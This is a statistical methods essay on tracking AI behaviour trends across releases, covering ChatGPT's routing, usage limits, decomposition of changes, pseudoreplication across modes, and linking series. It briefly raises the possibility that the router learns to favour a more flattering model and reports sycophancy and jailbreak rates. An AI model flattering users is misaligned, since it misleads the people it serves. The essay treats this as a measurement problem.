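Retraining the router can change the share of requests each model receives. OpenAI trains it on signals such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often answers are correct. Training on preferences could affect a sycophancy series, because if people like flattering answers, the router could learn to send more requests to the more flattering model. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but testing each model separately couldn't detect it.

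A router fault can also change which models a sample measures. 9to5Mac (2025) reports that the router was down for much of GPT-5's launch day, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this may have made GPT-5 seem less capable. Anyone who sampled ChatGPT that day measured an unusual mix of models.

Usage limits also send requests to a different model. Soon after launch, Plus subscribers could send 100 messages every three hours before a smaller model took over, according to The Decoder. By mid-2026, OpenAI allowed 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours. If 24% of requests need the reasoning model, but half of those arrive after the user has reached a limit and go to gpt-5-thinking-mini, the SimpleQA results imply that the product's false-answer rate falls from 0.453 to 0.436. The rate of correct answers also falls, from 0.482 to 0.442, because the mini model leaves about half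 the questions unanswered. On a chart of false answers alone, a tighter limit would look like an improvement in honesty.

Finally, users change plans. Someone who moves from the free plan to Plus gets different limits and, since August 2026, a different default model. The average for all users can therefore change even if the average within each plan stays the same.

### What the published usage shares count

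The best-known figures on reasoning use come from a post by Altman on 10 August 2025, three days after GPT-5's launch. He wrote that "the percentage of users using reasoning models each day" had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users (quoted in Willison, 2025). These are shares of users, but the formula requires the share of requests.

An analyst can convert one into the other with two more numbers:

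share of messages = u × a × f

The share of messages that a reasoning model answers is u × a × f, where u is the share of users who use reasoning that day, a is the number of messages they send relative to the average user, and f is the fraction of their messages that a reasoning model answers. If the 24% of Plus users who use reasoning that day send an average number of messages and use reasoning for one in ten of them, reasoning answers 2.4% of all Plus messages. If they send twice the average and use reasoning for half, the share is 24%. Altman did not give a or f.

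The earlier percentages mostly reflect people who picked a reasoning model by hand, while the later ones also include the router's choices. Usage limits were also changing that week. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Altman cited the growth in reasoning use as a reason to raise them, and that he expected use to keep growing. The 7% and 24% therefore describe a few days in August 2025, and an analyst shouldn't apply them to later releases.

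Other published shares are rare. WinCentral, a weak source, gives another share of people, reporting that fewer than 1% of paid subscribers used the lightest thinking setting, which OpenAI removed in June 2026.

### The router from 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give dates for most changes that could have affected the mix.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | The router launches with GPT-5 |
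| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking; Plus users get 3,000 Thinking messages a week |
| 17 September 2025 | The default thinking time for Plus becomes shorter |
| 3 October 2025 | The router sends conversations that show acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for free and Go users; GPT-5.2 launches |
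| 9 April 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant Mini replaces GPT-5 Instant Mini as the model used after limits |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol starts to give Plus and Pro users both instant and reasoned answers; Luna becomes the free default that week |
| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for Plus and Pro, though ChatGPT can still switch for safety |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 starts to reach ChatGPT conversations |

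The December 2025 change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The article cites WIRED, whose unnamed source said slow reasoning answers had reduced the number of daily users, and also points to the cost of running reasoning models. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Whichever reason mattered most, the share of reasoning answers depended on business decisions as well as on what each question needed.

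The April 2026 entry shows how a product can keep using an older model alongside a newer one. Until then, someone who reached the limit for GPT-5.3 Instant got a small model from the original GPT-5 generation, so a product average labeled "GPT-5.3" would have included the small model's answers. Later that month, OpenAI added "Fast answers", which lets ChatGPT reply to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready, without using the person's past chats or memory. An analyst who samples the product with short factual questions may be measuring this feature.

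A single component of a routed product can change without getting a new name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and unintentionally reduced that of a third, Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February. Results collected in ChatGPT at the Extended setting between those dates belong to a different configuration from results collected before or after.

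By late 2026, a user's plan and chosen thinking level mostly determined which model answered in ChatGPT. The table is based on OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which describes the arrangement at the end of October.

| Plan | Default model in Chat | How a request gets more thinking | Automatic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna | The user selects Think, which uses the same model | None listed for text chats |
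| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | The user selects Medium or High | Another model may take over at a thinking limit |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | As for Plus, with Extra High and a Pro option that runs GPT-6 Astra | On the $200 plan, GPT-5.6 at Medium takes over after the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol | As for Pro | A setting lets ChatGPT add thinking to Instant answers |

According to OpenAI's 7 October release note, free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna from 8 October, but OpenAI's help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for the free plan. The rollout may have been incomplete, or OpenAI may not have updated the page. Free users probably make up most of ChatGPT's audience, so the analyst should find out which model they had before calculating an average for the whole product.

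Since then, paid users have moved further ahead of free users. unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 is rolling out in Chat to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, but not to free or Go users. If paid users accounted for 20% of challenging conversations, the new model's gain of about 14 points in safety compliance would raise the average for all users by only 2.8 points.

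Another change to limits is due in December. According to ifanr's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), advanced reasoning, Work and Codex will share one allowance for Plus, Pro and Business users, while Instant chats are unaffected. Heavy Codex users may then have less reasoning left for ordinary questions, so the mix of reasoning and Instant answers in Chat could change even if no new model is released.

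### Separating better models from a different mix

When both the models and the shares change, an analyst can divide the change in the average between them. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa set out the method in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). Demographers use it, for example, to find out how much of a difference between two countries' death rates comes from their age structures. For a routed product, the calculation is:

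change in P = Σ (average share × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in share)

Each average is the midpoint between the old and new values, and Σ adds up the results for all components. The first sum is the part due to the components, and the second is the part due to the mix.

The SimpleQA rates from the GPT-5 system card can illustrate this. Suppose that before the launch, 7% of requests went to o3 and the rest to GPT-4o. Afterward, 24% went to gpt-5-thinking and the rest to gpt-5-main.

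| | Fast model | Reasoning model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.93 | 0.07 | |
| False-answer rate before | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.516 |
| Share after | 0.76 | 0.24 | |
| False-answer rate after | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.453 |

The average falls by 0.063. The two parts are:

Components: 0.845 × (−0.05) + 0.155 × (−0.06) = −0.052

Mix: 0.495 × (−0.17) + 0.430 × 0.17 = −0.011

About five-sixths of the improvement comes from better models and one-sixth from greater use of reasoning. Using midpoints avoids choosing between old and new shares, though the choice hardly matters here, since the part due to better models would be 0.051 with the old shares and 0.052 with the new ones.

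This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in ChatGPT. SimpleQA's questions are much harder than typical user questions, and Altman's percentages are shares of users. ChatGPT also offered more than two models both before and after the launch. Adding the small models would require their rates and shares, and a predecessor for each.

The same shares give a very different result for OpenAI's jailbreak test on nonviolent crime. The rates of unsafe answers were 6.3% for GPT-4o, 1.5% for o3, 6.6% for gpt-5-main and 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. The average falls from 5.96% to 5.14% entirely because more requests go to reasoning models, which are much harder to jailbreak. This change in mix lowers the average by 0.93 points, while changes in the component models' own rates raise it by 0.10 points.

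The difference between the share of users and the share of messages now matters. If the 7% and 24% of users corresponded to 2% and 6% of messages, the false-answer rate would still fall by 0.053, but the rate of unsafe answers would barely change, from 6.20% to 6.23%.

With two components, the part of the change due to the mix equals the change in the reasoning share multiplied by the average gap between the two models, so the shares matter less when the gap is small. The sycophancy scores of gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking differ by only 0.012, so moving 17% of requests from one to the other would change the average by 0.002, whereas gpt-5-main scored 0.093 lower than GPT-4o. A full decomposition isn't possible without a score for o3, but the mix within GPT-5 has little effect on this measure.

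For Plus and Pro users, the gap may have narrowed in August 2026, when one model began to give both kinds of answer. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, not a switch to a model with its own style. Analysts can check whether the gap narrowed by running their behavior test at both ends of the effort slider.

### Why a model's test score may not fit the requests it receives

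The calculations so far use each model's error rate on a common set of prompts, but a router doesn't assign requests at random. If it sends hard requests to the reasoning model, that model's error rate in use may be higher than on the common set, and the fast model's may be lower.

In an invented example, 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard. The router sends every easy request to the fast model and every hard one to the reasoning model.

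| | Errors on easy requests (%) | Errors on hard requests (%) | Errors on a common test set (%) | Errors on the requests it receives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 5 | 40 | 12 | 5 |
| Reasoning model | 4 | 20 | 7.2 | 20 |

The reasoning model is better at both kinds of request, but its error rate in use is four times the fast model's (20% versus 5%) because the router sends it more of the harder kind. The fast model handles 80% of requests, so the product's true error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. Multiplying the usage shares by the models' test error rates gives 11%, which would be correct only if the router chose at random.

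The router's quality therefore matters as well as the shares. If OpenAI replaced a random router with this perfect one, the error rate would fall from 11% to 8% with the same models and shares. An analyst who applied Kitagawa's method to error rates from live traffic would attribute the 3-point fall to the components, because each model's measured rate would have changed. To avoid this mistake, the analyst needs shares and rates for each request type within each component, and should hold the mix of request types constant.

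The risk is greatest for sensitive conversations, which many behavior studies examine. Before October 2025, ChatGPT's router sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. That month, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, said it now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and began routing them to Instant for people using Auto or a non-reasoning model. Live results for both models could have shifted in October just because different people were talking to them. Running a fixed set of distress prompts on each model before and after the update would avoid this problem.

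Free users then lost this routing in December. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified the change by saying GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure the model's answers to test prompts, so they don't show how often the product handles a real crisis well. Plus and Pro users kept safety switching after the rest of the automatic routing ended, so a test of the selected model can still miss what happens in a sensitive conversation.

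Selection remains even without a router, because users choose the setting themselves. Users who move the slider to High probably ask harder questions than users who leave it on Instant. Comparing complaint rates or live error rates between the settings would repeat the mistake in the invented example.

### What to plot

A study of how training changes behavior should plot each component separately, comparing it with its own predecessor on the same prompts, so that a change in routing can't create a false trend. A study of what people experience should plot the product as a whole, preferably using a random sample of real answers, which reflects the router's choices, usage limits and users' own settings. The sample should include free and paid users in proportion to their use, or the study should report the two groups separately.

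Outsiders rarely have such a sample, and they can't easily reproduce the routing. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's design among the details OpenAI has not disclosed, and API requests bypass the router.

When the shares are secret, an analyst can still calculate limits on the average, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest component rates. On SimpleQA, the two-model average was between 0.46 and 0.52 before GPT-5 and between 0.40 and 0.47 afterward, so the change was between a fall of 0.12 and a rise of 0.01. These two extremes are the crossed comparisons from the GPT-5 lineages, in which everyone switches from one type of model to the other.

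It also helps to calculate what share of requests would have to go to each model for the conclusion to change. The SimpleQA average would have failed to improve only if at least 83% of requests had gone to o3 before the launch and almost none went to gpt-5-thinking afterward. Altman's figures make that very unlikely, so an analyst can report an improvement without knowing the exact shares. For the jailbreak test, if 7% of requests went to o3 before, the average improves only if more than about 10% go to gpt-5-thinking afterward. An analyst who doesn't know whether the share was above 10% shouldn't report whether the product improved or worsened on that test.

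Another option is to fix the shares for the whole series, for example at 90% fast and 10% reasoning. The SimpleQA average then falls from 0.514 to 0.463, and any change must come from the component models. Analysts should label the series a fixed-mix index and give the shares on the chart, because the index leaves out real changes in how people use the product.

Analysts can also test ChatGPT by sending the same prompts from a free account and a paid one, each in a new conversation, and recording which model answers. In August 2025, users could see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. The results show how the product behaves and how often it routes to each model for those prompts, but not for ordinary traffic.

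Any product series should mark the dates of known routing changes. The most important is 11 December 2025, because GPT-5.2 launched and free users lost automatic switching on the same day. A jump in the product's behavior on that date could come from either change, and only separate measurements of the models can help tell them apart.

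## Fitting a trend when one release gives several values

Eight hybrid releases, each tested in standard mode and thinking mode, give 16 values. An ordinary line fitted to all 16 will have a reasonable slope, but its margin of error will be too narrow because both modes of a release use the same weights.

### Why two modes are not two data points

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) gives the example of ten rats, five of them treated, each tested for coordination on three days. Counting the 30 results as 30 rats gives a p-value of 0.045, so the treatment effect looks significant. But ten rats leave only 8 degrees of freedom (independent values available for estimating the error), and the same test statistic then gives a p-value of 0.069.

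A release corresponds to a rat in this example. If a new training method makes one release unusually sycophantic for its date, it will probably do so in both modes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an extreme version of the mistake, in which researchers treat 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists testing one model under several conditions as a source of dependence.

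For n releases with m modes each, the number of independent points the values are worth is:

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between modes of the same release after the analyst removes the trend and the average mode gap from the scores. The raw scores would correlate anyway if both modes improved over time. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that the correction in the denominator is exact when groups are equal in size and all observations in a group share the same value of the explanatory variable. Two modes of one release meet the second condition because they have the same date.

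With eight releases, two modes and r = 0.8, the effective sample size is 16 / 1.8, or about 8.9.

| Correlation r | Eight releases, two modes | Eight releases, five effort settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

At r = 0.8, even an unlimited number of settings could not raise the effective sample size above 10. Testing the second mode reduces the standard error of the slope by only 5%. Testing a ninth release in one mode reduces the standard error by 16% if the releases are evenly spaced, partly because the series then covers a longer period.

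The mistake can be far larger when every prompt has its own row in the data. Cameron and Miller describe an analysis of wages for 18,946 people in 49 US states, with an explanatory variable measured at the state level. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but the correct standard error was 3.7 times the ordinary one. An analyst who tests eight releases on 400 prompts and enters 3,200 results faces the same problem, because all 400 results from a release have the same release date.

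### Why the mode gap becomes more precise

The correlation that adds so little to the slope helps when estimating the mode gap. As with paired prompts, subtraction cancels whatever both modes share. If σ² is the variance of a single value around the trend, the variance of the average gap across n releases is:

2σ²(1 − r) / n

With σ = 3 points, n = 8 and r = 0.8, the standard error of the gap is 0.67 points. With no correlation it would be 1.5 points. To match the smaller figure without pairing, an analyst would need 40 releases tested in standard mode and 40 others tested in thinking mode.

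The right sample size therefore depends on the question. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, define it in terms of pairs, each consisting of an entity and the intervention applied to it. They found pseudoreplication in 46% of a sample of animal studies in which researchers treated parents and measured the effects in offspring.

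A reply, *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, disputes how they count repeated measurements of one mouse under two treatments. The measurements are not independent, because they share the mouse's genes, age and environment. Treating them as independent does not produce extra false positives if the mouse receives each treatment once, but it can if the mouse receives each treatment several times. Similarly, if each release has one standard and one thinking score, ignoring the pairing only makes the gap between modes look less certain than it is. An analyst who runs each mode five times and counts every run as independent risks finding a gap that doesn't exist.

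### A regression for eight releases

The following invented failure rates, in percent, come from eight evenly spaced hybrid releases.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mode | 24 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Thinking mode | 19 | 16 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Mode gap | −5 | −5 | −4 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −4 |

A regression that respects the pairing is:

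yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁tᵢ + β₂Mⱼ + β₃tᵢMⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the failure rate of release i in mode j. The date tᵢ counts releases from the middle of the series, so it runs from −3.5 to 3.5. M is −½ for standard mode and +½ for thinking mode. With this coding, β₀ is the average failure rate, 16.4%.

| Term | What it measures | Estimate | 95% interval | Interval if the 16 values were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
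| β₁, date effect | Change per release, averaged over the modes | −1.40 | −1.92 to −0.89 | −1.75 to −1.06 |
| β₂, mode effect | Mode gap at the middle of the series | −4.5 | −5.3 to −3.7 | −6.1 to −2.9 |
| β₃, interaction | Change in the mode gap per release | +0.12 | −0.24 to +0.48 | −0.56 to +0.80 |

Treating the values as independent makes the trend look too certain and the other two effects too uncertain. Even with the correct method, the interaction is hard to estimate. Over the seven steps from the first release to the last, the interval for the change in the gap runs from a narrowing of 3.3 points to a widening of 1.7. So eight releases can be enough to establish a decline and a mode gap, but not whether the gap is stable.

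The term uᵢ is the random effect for release i, which shifts both of its modes up or down together. The regression treats these shifts as draws from a bell curve and estimates their variance. The term eᵢⱼ is the residual for release i in mode j. The correlation r is the variance of u divided by the sum of the variances of u and e, the definition that *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* uses for medical trials. In the invented data r is about 0.78, but its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.96. With eight releases, an effective sample size calculated from the estimated r is therefore not very reliable.

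Release has to be a random effect because a separate fixed effect for each release would account for all the variation that the date could explain. In R's lme4 package, the formula is `score ~ date * mode + (1 | release)`.

A regression with one row per prompt needs more terms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) covers a related case, in which several models answer the same grouped questions. It uses a random effect for each group and another for each question within the group, because the group effect alone doesn't account for the pairing of answers to the same question. A trend across releases needs random effects for each prompt, each release and each combination of release and mode. The paper recommends the Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger approximation for the degrees of freedom. With eight releases, either should give about 6 for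 the date effect. A value in the thousands means that the analysis is treating prompts as if they were releases.

### When a simpler fit is wiser

If every release has a score in both modes, two ordinary line fits give the same estimates and intervals as the regression above. One fits the eight releases' average scores across the two modes against date and gives the trend. The other fits the eight gaps between modes against date and gives the average gap and its change over time. Lazic recommends averaging as an alternative to a random effect. Averaging is easier to check and doesn't need an estimate of r. It also avoids a common failure in small datasets, where the software estimates the variance of the release effects as zero and so treats the modes as independent.

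Averages aren't comparable across releases when some releases have only one mode. If every release has the same mode available, the analyst can fit that mode alone, which loses little precision when r is high. The full regression is most useful when neither mode covers the whole series, but then its results depend heavily on the few releases that have both.

More complex statistical models need more data. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, fits a series of models from simple to complex to check whether the results depend on the choice of random effects. The most complex model allows for a system doing unusually well on one item and badly on another. The equivalent for a hybrid series would allow the gap between modes to differ for each release. This would require repeated runs, because one score per mode isn't enough to separate a real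 difference in the gap from noise.

Another common method, cluster-robust standard errors, corrects the error margins after an ordinary fit without modeling the correlation. But it needs many groups, and Cameron and Miller say that anything below 20 to 50 can be too few. *GYROval* (2026) reports that even with 11 to 20 language models, more than the eight releases here, tests meant to give 5% false positives give 8% to 12%. With the averages, the analyst should multiply the standard error by 2.45, the value for 6 degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96.

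When there are very few models, *A validity-guided workflow* advises treating comparisons between them as descriptions of those models. With eight releases, 2,000 good prompts can be enough to show whether failures fell between the first and the last, since measuring that change depends mainly on the quality and number of the prompts. Showing that the developer's methods are steadily reducing failures, so that the ninth release will probably fail less often, also requires enough releases, and more prompts can't make up for a shortage of them. Eight releases are also too few for a reliable two-trend fit like the one Epoch AI uses for capability.

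### Releases also resemble their predecessors

A random effect per release assumes that releases are independent, which is doubtful when developers reuse base models, data and training methods. If one release is unusually cautious for its date, the next may be too. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) warns that even separate language models "are not mutually independent systems".

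Suppose deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring releases, 0.25 between releases two steps apart, and so on. For eight evenly spaced releases, the true standard error of the slope is then about 30% larger than the one calculated by assuming the deviations are independent. The gap is usually larger in practice, because a line fitted to a short series absorbs some of the shared drift, so the scatter around the line is smaller than the scatter around the true trend.

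Linguists have the same problem with languages that descend from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that a random effect for each language family captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores which languages within the family are closely related. In a chart of models from several developers, a random effect for each developer would likewise treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as equally close to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 5.5.

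One remedy is to sample only distantly related languages and discard the rest. Macklin-Cordes and Round argue in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) that this wastes data and still doesn't achieve independence. They prefer methods that keep every language and use the family tree to model how similar any two should be. For AI models, the lineage graph could serve as the family tree, but the analyst would also need to know how much each release changed from its predecessor, which developers seldom publish. Lineages also merge, as OpenAI's Instant and Thinking lines did, so an ordinary family tree doesn't fit them.

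With eight releases, it is more realistic to try several assumed correlations between neighboring releases, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and report how the interval changes. A decline that is clear only at a correlation of zero is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

### Linking a standard-mode series to a thinking-mode series

The regression needs some releases with both modes, but a real lineage may have only one such release. In another invented example, a hybrid follows three releases in standard mode and precedes two tested only in thinking mode. The values are failure rates in percent.

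| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mode | 20 | 17 | 14 | 12 | none | none |
| Thinking mode | none | none | none | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Switching to the thinking scores at release 4 gives the series 20, 17, 14, 7, 6, 5, with a slope of −3.3 points per release. Part of that fall comes from the change of mode. Linking removes this part by using the hybrid at release 4, which scores 5 points lower with thinking than without. Adding 5 points to the thinking scores of releases 5 and 6 gives 20, 17, 14, 12, 11, 10, with a slope of −2.0.

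The linked slope depends on the accuracy of the 5-point gap. If the true gap were 7 points, the last two values would be 13 and 12, and the slope would be about −1.54. A 2-point error in the gap moves the slope by about 0.46, so an analyst who wants to keep the slope error below 0.25 needs to know the gap to within about 1.1 points.

The reported uncertainty should include the error in the gap. The scatter around the linked line gives the slope a standard error of 0.24. If the standard error of the gap is 1 point, it contributes 0.23. Assuming the two errors are independent, the total is √(0.24² + 0.23²) = 0.33. Only more testing of hybrids in both modes can reduce the gap's contribution. Testing more prompts on release 6 would not reduce it, because the same correction applies to releases 5 and 6.

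An analyst who tested the hybrid only in thinking mode could still fit one slope and a step between the modes. In this example, the slope would still be −2.0 and the gap 5 points, but the 95% interval for the gap would run from −1.3 to 11.3. Including the single standard-mode score for release 4 therefore makes the estimate of the gap much more precise.

Adding a fixed number of points is not the only way to link. Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008), in *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, describe two alternatives. One multiplies each score by the ratio seen in the overlap, which here is 12/7. The other, designed for proportions, makes the correction smaller near 0% and 100%:

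adjusted value = y + Δ × y(1 − y) / (y_T(1 − y_T))

Here y is the score to adjust, Δ is the gap in the overlap, and y_T is the overlap release's score in the mode the analyst is converting from.

| Method | Release 5 | Release 6 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 points | 11.0 | 10.0 | −2.00 |
| Multiply by 12/7 | 10.3 | 8.6 | −2.27 |
| Formula for proportions | 10.3 | 8.6 | −2.25 |

The choice of method changes the slope by about as much as a 1-point error in the gap. The analyst can't tell from one overlap release which method is right, and so should choose before seeing the slope. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can also produce impossible values. For example, subtracting 5 points to convert a standard-mode failure rate of 4% to thinking mode would give −1%.

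Statistical offices more often adjust the old values to the new level. Here, that changes the first three scores to 15, 12 and 9 and leaves the slope at −2.0. This is useful for a developer whose new models always think, because future releases need no adjustment.

### Does the gap stay constant?

All these methods assume that the relationship between the modes stays the same, whether it is a fixed gap, a fixed ratio or the formula for proportions. Uneven training of the two modes or leaked reasoning in standard mode could break that assumption. Across the eight hybrids, the gap shows no clear trend but ranges from 3 to 6 points, so an analyst who had only one of those releases as a link could have estimated a gap as small as 3 points or as large as 6.

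A later hybrid can test whether the gap between modes stays constant. Suppose release 7 of the linked series scores 9% in standard mode and 5% in thinking mode, a gap of 4 points, compared with 5 points at release 4. If both gaps have a standard error of 1 point, they differ by 1 ± 2.8 points, which is consistent with no change but also with a change large enough to affect the slope. If the analyst assumes the gap shrank evenly between the two releases, the slope over the first six releases changes only from −2.0 to −2.1.

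For Claude, the published data are too imprecise for this test. The gap between modes in harmless responses differs by 0.18 points between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about ±1.04 points, which is larger than either gap. Testing Haiku 5.5, which still has a standard mode, would show whether the gap looks similar in the newer generation, though a smaller model is an imperfect substitute for Opus.

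### How official statistics join series

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they change a survey. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2017), in *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns*, distinguish changes in processing from changes in data collection. After a change in processing, such as a new classification of industries, an office can often reprocess its existing data. New questionnaires or interview methods require a parallel run, in which both versions of the survey run at the same time. A new grader in a behavior study is like a change in processing, because the analyst can regrade the stored answers. A change of mode is like a new interview method, and a hybrid model allows a parallel run because it can be tested in both modes.

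In 2005, the Dutch statistics office changed its crime survey without a parallel run because it lacked the budget for one. The estimated number of offenses rose sharply while the government was trying to reduce crime, and the office had to use a time series model to separate the effect of the new method from any real change. Such models assume that the underlying trend didn't shift at the same time. That assumption can fail for a behavior series if a developer introduces thinking mode and new safety training in one release. When the office changed the survey again in 2008, it interviewed about 6,500 people with the new method alongside 19,000 with the old one. It continued parallel runs every year until 2012.

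Another Dutch survey, on satisfaction with the police, allows a rare direct test of the constant-gap assumption, because the 2008 paper reports results from both the old and new surveys for two consecutive years.

| Year | Old survey (%) | New survey (%) | Gap in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 61.75 | 52.38 | 9.37 (1.55) |
| 2006 | 63.40 | 55.14 | 8.26 (1.02) |

The old survey's results had stayed between 62% and 68%, so the change of method had a larger effect than all the movement in the earlier series. Van den Brakel and colleagues used the 2005 gap to predict the new survey's 2006 result and got 54.19%, about 1 point too low. Using the 2006 gap to predict the 2005 result gave 53.40%, about 1 point too high. Neither error was statistically significant. But the two gaps differ by 1.1 points with a margin of about ±3.6, so a change of several points can't be ruled out,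 even with a survey this large. The comparison also provides little evidence about adjustments reaching back to 1993. Van den Brakel and colleagues warn that the assumption becomes more doubtful the further an adjustment extends from the parallel run.

The Dutch labor force survey shows how to handle two changes in a row. The first, in 2010, raised estimated unemployment by 55,000 people, and the second, in 2012, lowered it by 2,000. Between the two, the statistical office kept publishing figures at the old level. It then adjusted the whole earlier series to the final level, so users faced only one break. An analyst who expects a developer to drop standard mode soon could likewise keep publishing the standard-mode series until the change, then convert it once. Each conversion has its own error, and these errors accumulate when conversions are chained.

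PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, links its rounds through questions that appear in more than one of them. The OECD changed the test's methods in 2015 without recalculating earlier results, and it includes the uncertainty from the change, called link error, when it tests whether a trend is significant. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) puts the link error for reading between 2000 and 2018 at 4.04 points. If a country's averages in those years each had a standard error of 3 points, including the link error would raise the standard error of the difference between them from 4.2 to 5.9 points. Behavior studies can use both ideas by keeping a core set of prompts and including the link error in every comparison that relies on the link.

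A statistical office can also publish the gap and leave the earlier series unadjusted. The 2017 paper calls this approach safe because it doesn't apply the gap to years in which nobody measured it, but users must then build a consistent series themselves. For a behavior series with one hybrid and no later test of the gap, the analyst can do the same by ending the standard-mode line at the hybrid, starting the thinking-mode line there, and printing the gap and its error beside the break. The analyst can also provide a linked line as an estimate, with a label stating that it assumes a constant gap.

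## Testing whether the conclusion depends on the assignment

Two careful analysts can choose different units and predecessors for the same releases. The simplest way to find out how much those choices affect the conclusion is to refit the trend under the alternatives.

Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models is a good practice case because Epoch publishes its sorting rule, scores and fitted lines. The data measure capability, so the slopes below don't show trends in honesty, sycophancy or refusal. The same checks apply to those trends, though, and a sorting rule can change their slopes in some of the same ways.

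### How Epoch sorts the models

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models, using scores as of 1 September 2026. It reports gains of about 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. A least-squares refit of the published scores gives 14.2 and 6.4.

Epoch sorts the models mainly by date, and the dividing line is the release of GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Later models all count as reasoning models. GPT-4.5 and the models before it count as non-reasoning, apart from seven: OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch then applies a frontier filter, keeping only models that beat every earlier model in their group when released. This leaves 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models.

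Anyone can apply the rule without finding out how each model was run. It also barely distorts the reasoning line. Qwen3-235B Instruct counts as a reasoning model although it has no thinking mode, and so does GPT-5.5 Instant, but neither is near the reasoning frontier. GPT-5.5 Instant was 18 points below the record when it came out, so its label doesn't change the line.

The problem is worse for the non-reasoning line, because the rule ends it in February 2025. The two lines overlap for less than six months, so comparing the two kinds of model also means comparing two periods. Anything else that sped up progress after 2024 will look like an effect of reasoning.

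Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, is the other unusual case because it can run with or without reasoning and so could belong to both groups. Its label doesn't affect the reasoning line, because o1 had already scored higher, but it could affect the non-reasoning line.

### Refitting the non-reasoning line

The refits below all use the September table, which predates Epoch AI's revision of the index. The last column gives the reasoning slope, 14.2, divided by the non-reasoning slope. According to Epoch AI, a slope in ECI points is meaningful only when compared with another slope.

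| Non-reasoning series | Points | ECI points a year | Reasoning slope is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's rule | 10 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet added at 141.80 | 10 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Extended with Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max | 12 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Extended with Grok 3 as well | 13 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 represented by its June 2023 snapshot | 11 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Starting at Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
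| Starting at Claude 3 Opus, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.80 | 9 | 12.7 | 1.1 |

Adding Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaves the number of points at ten. Its score of 141.80 is higher than the 137.63 of GPT-4.5, which came out three days later, so GPT-4.5 no longer sets a record and the filter drops it.

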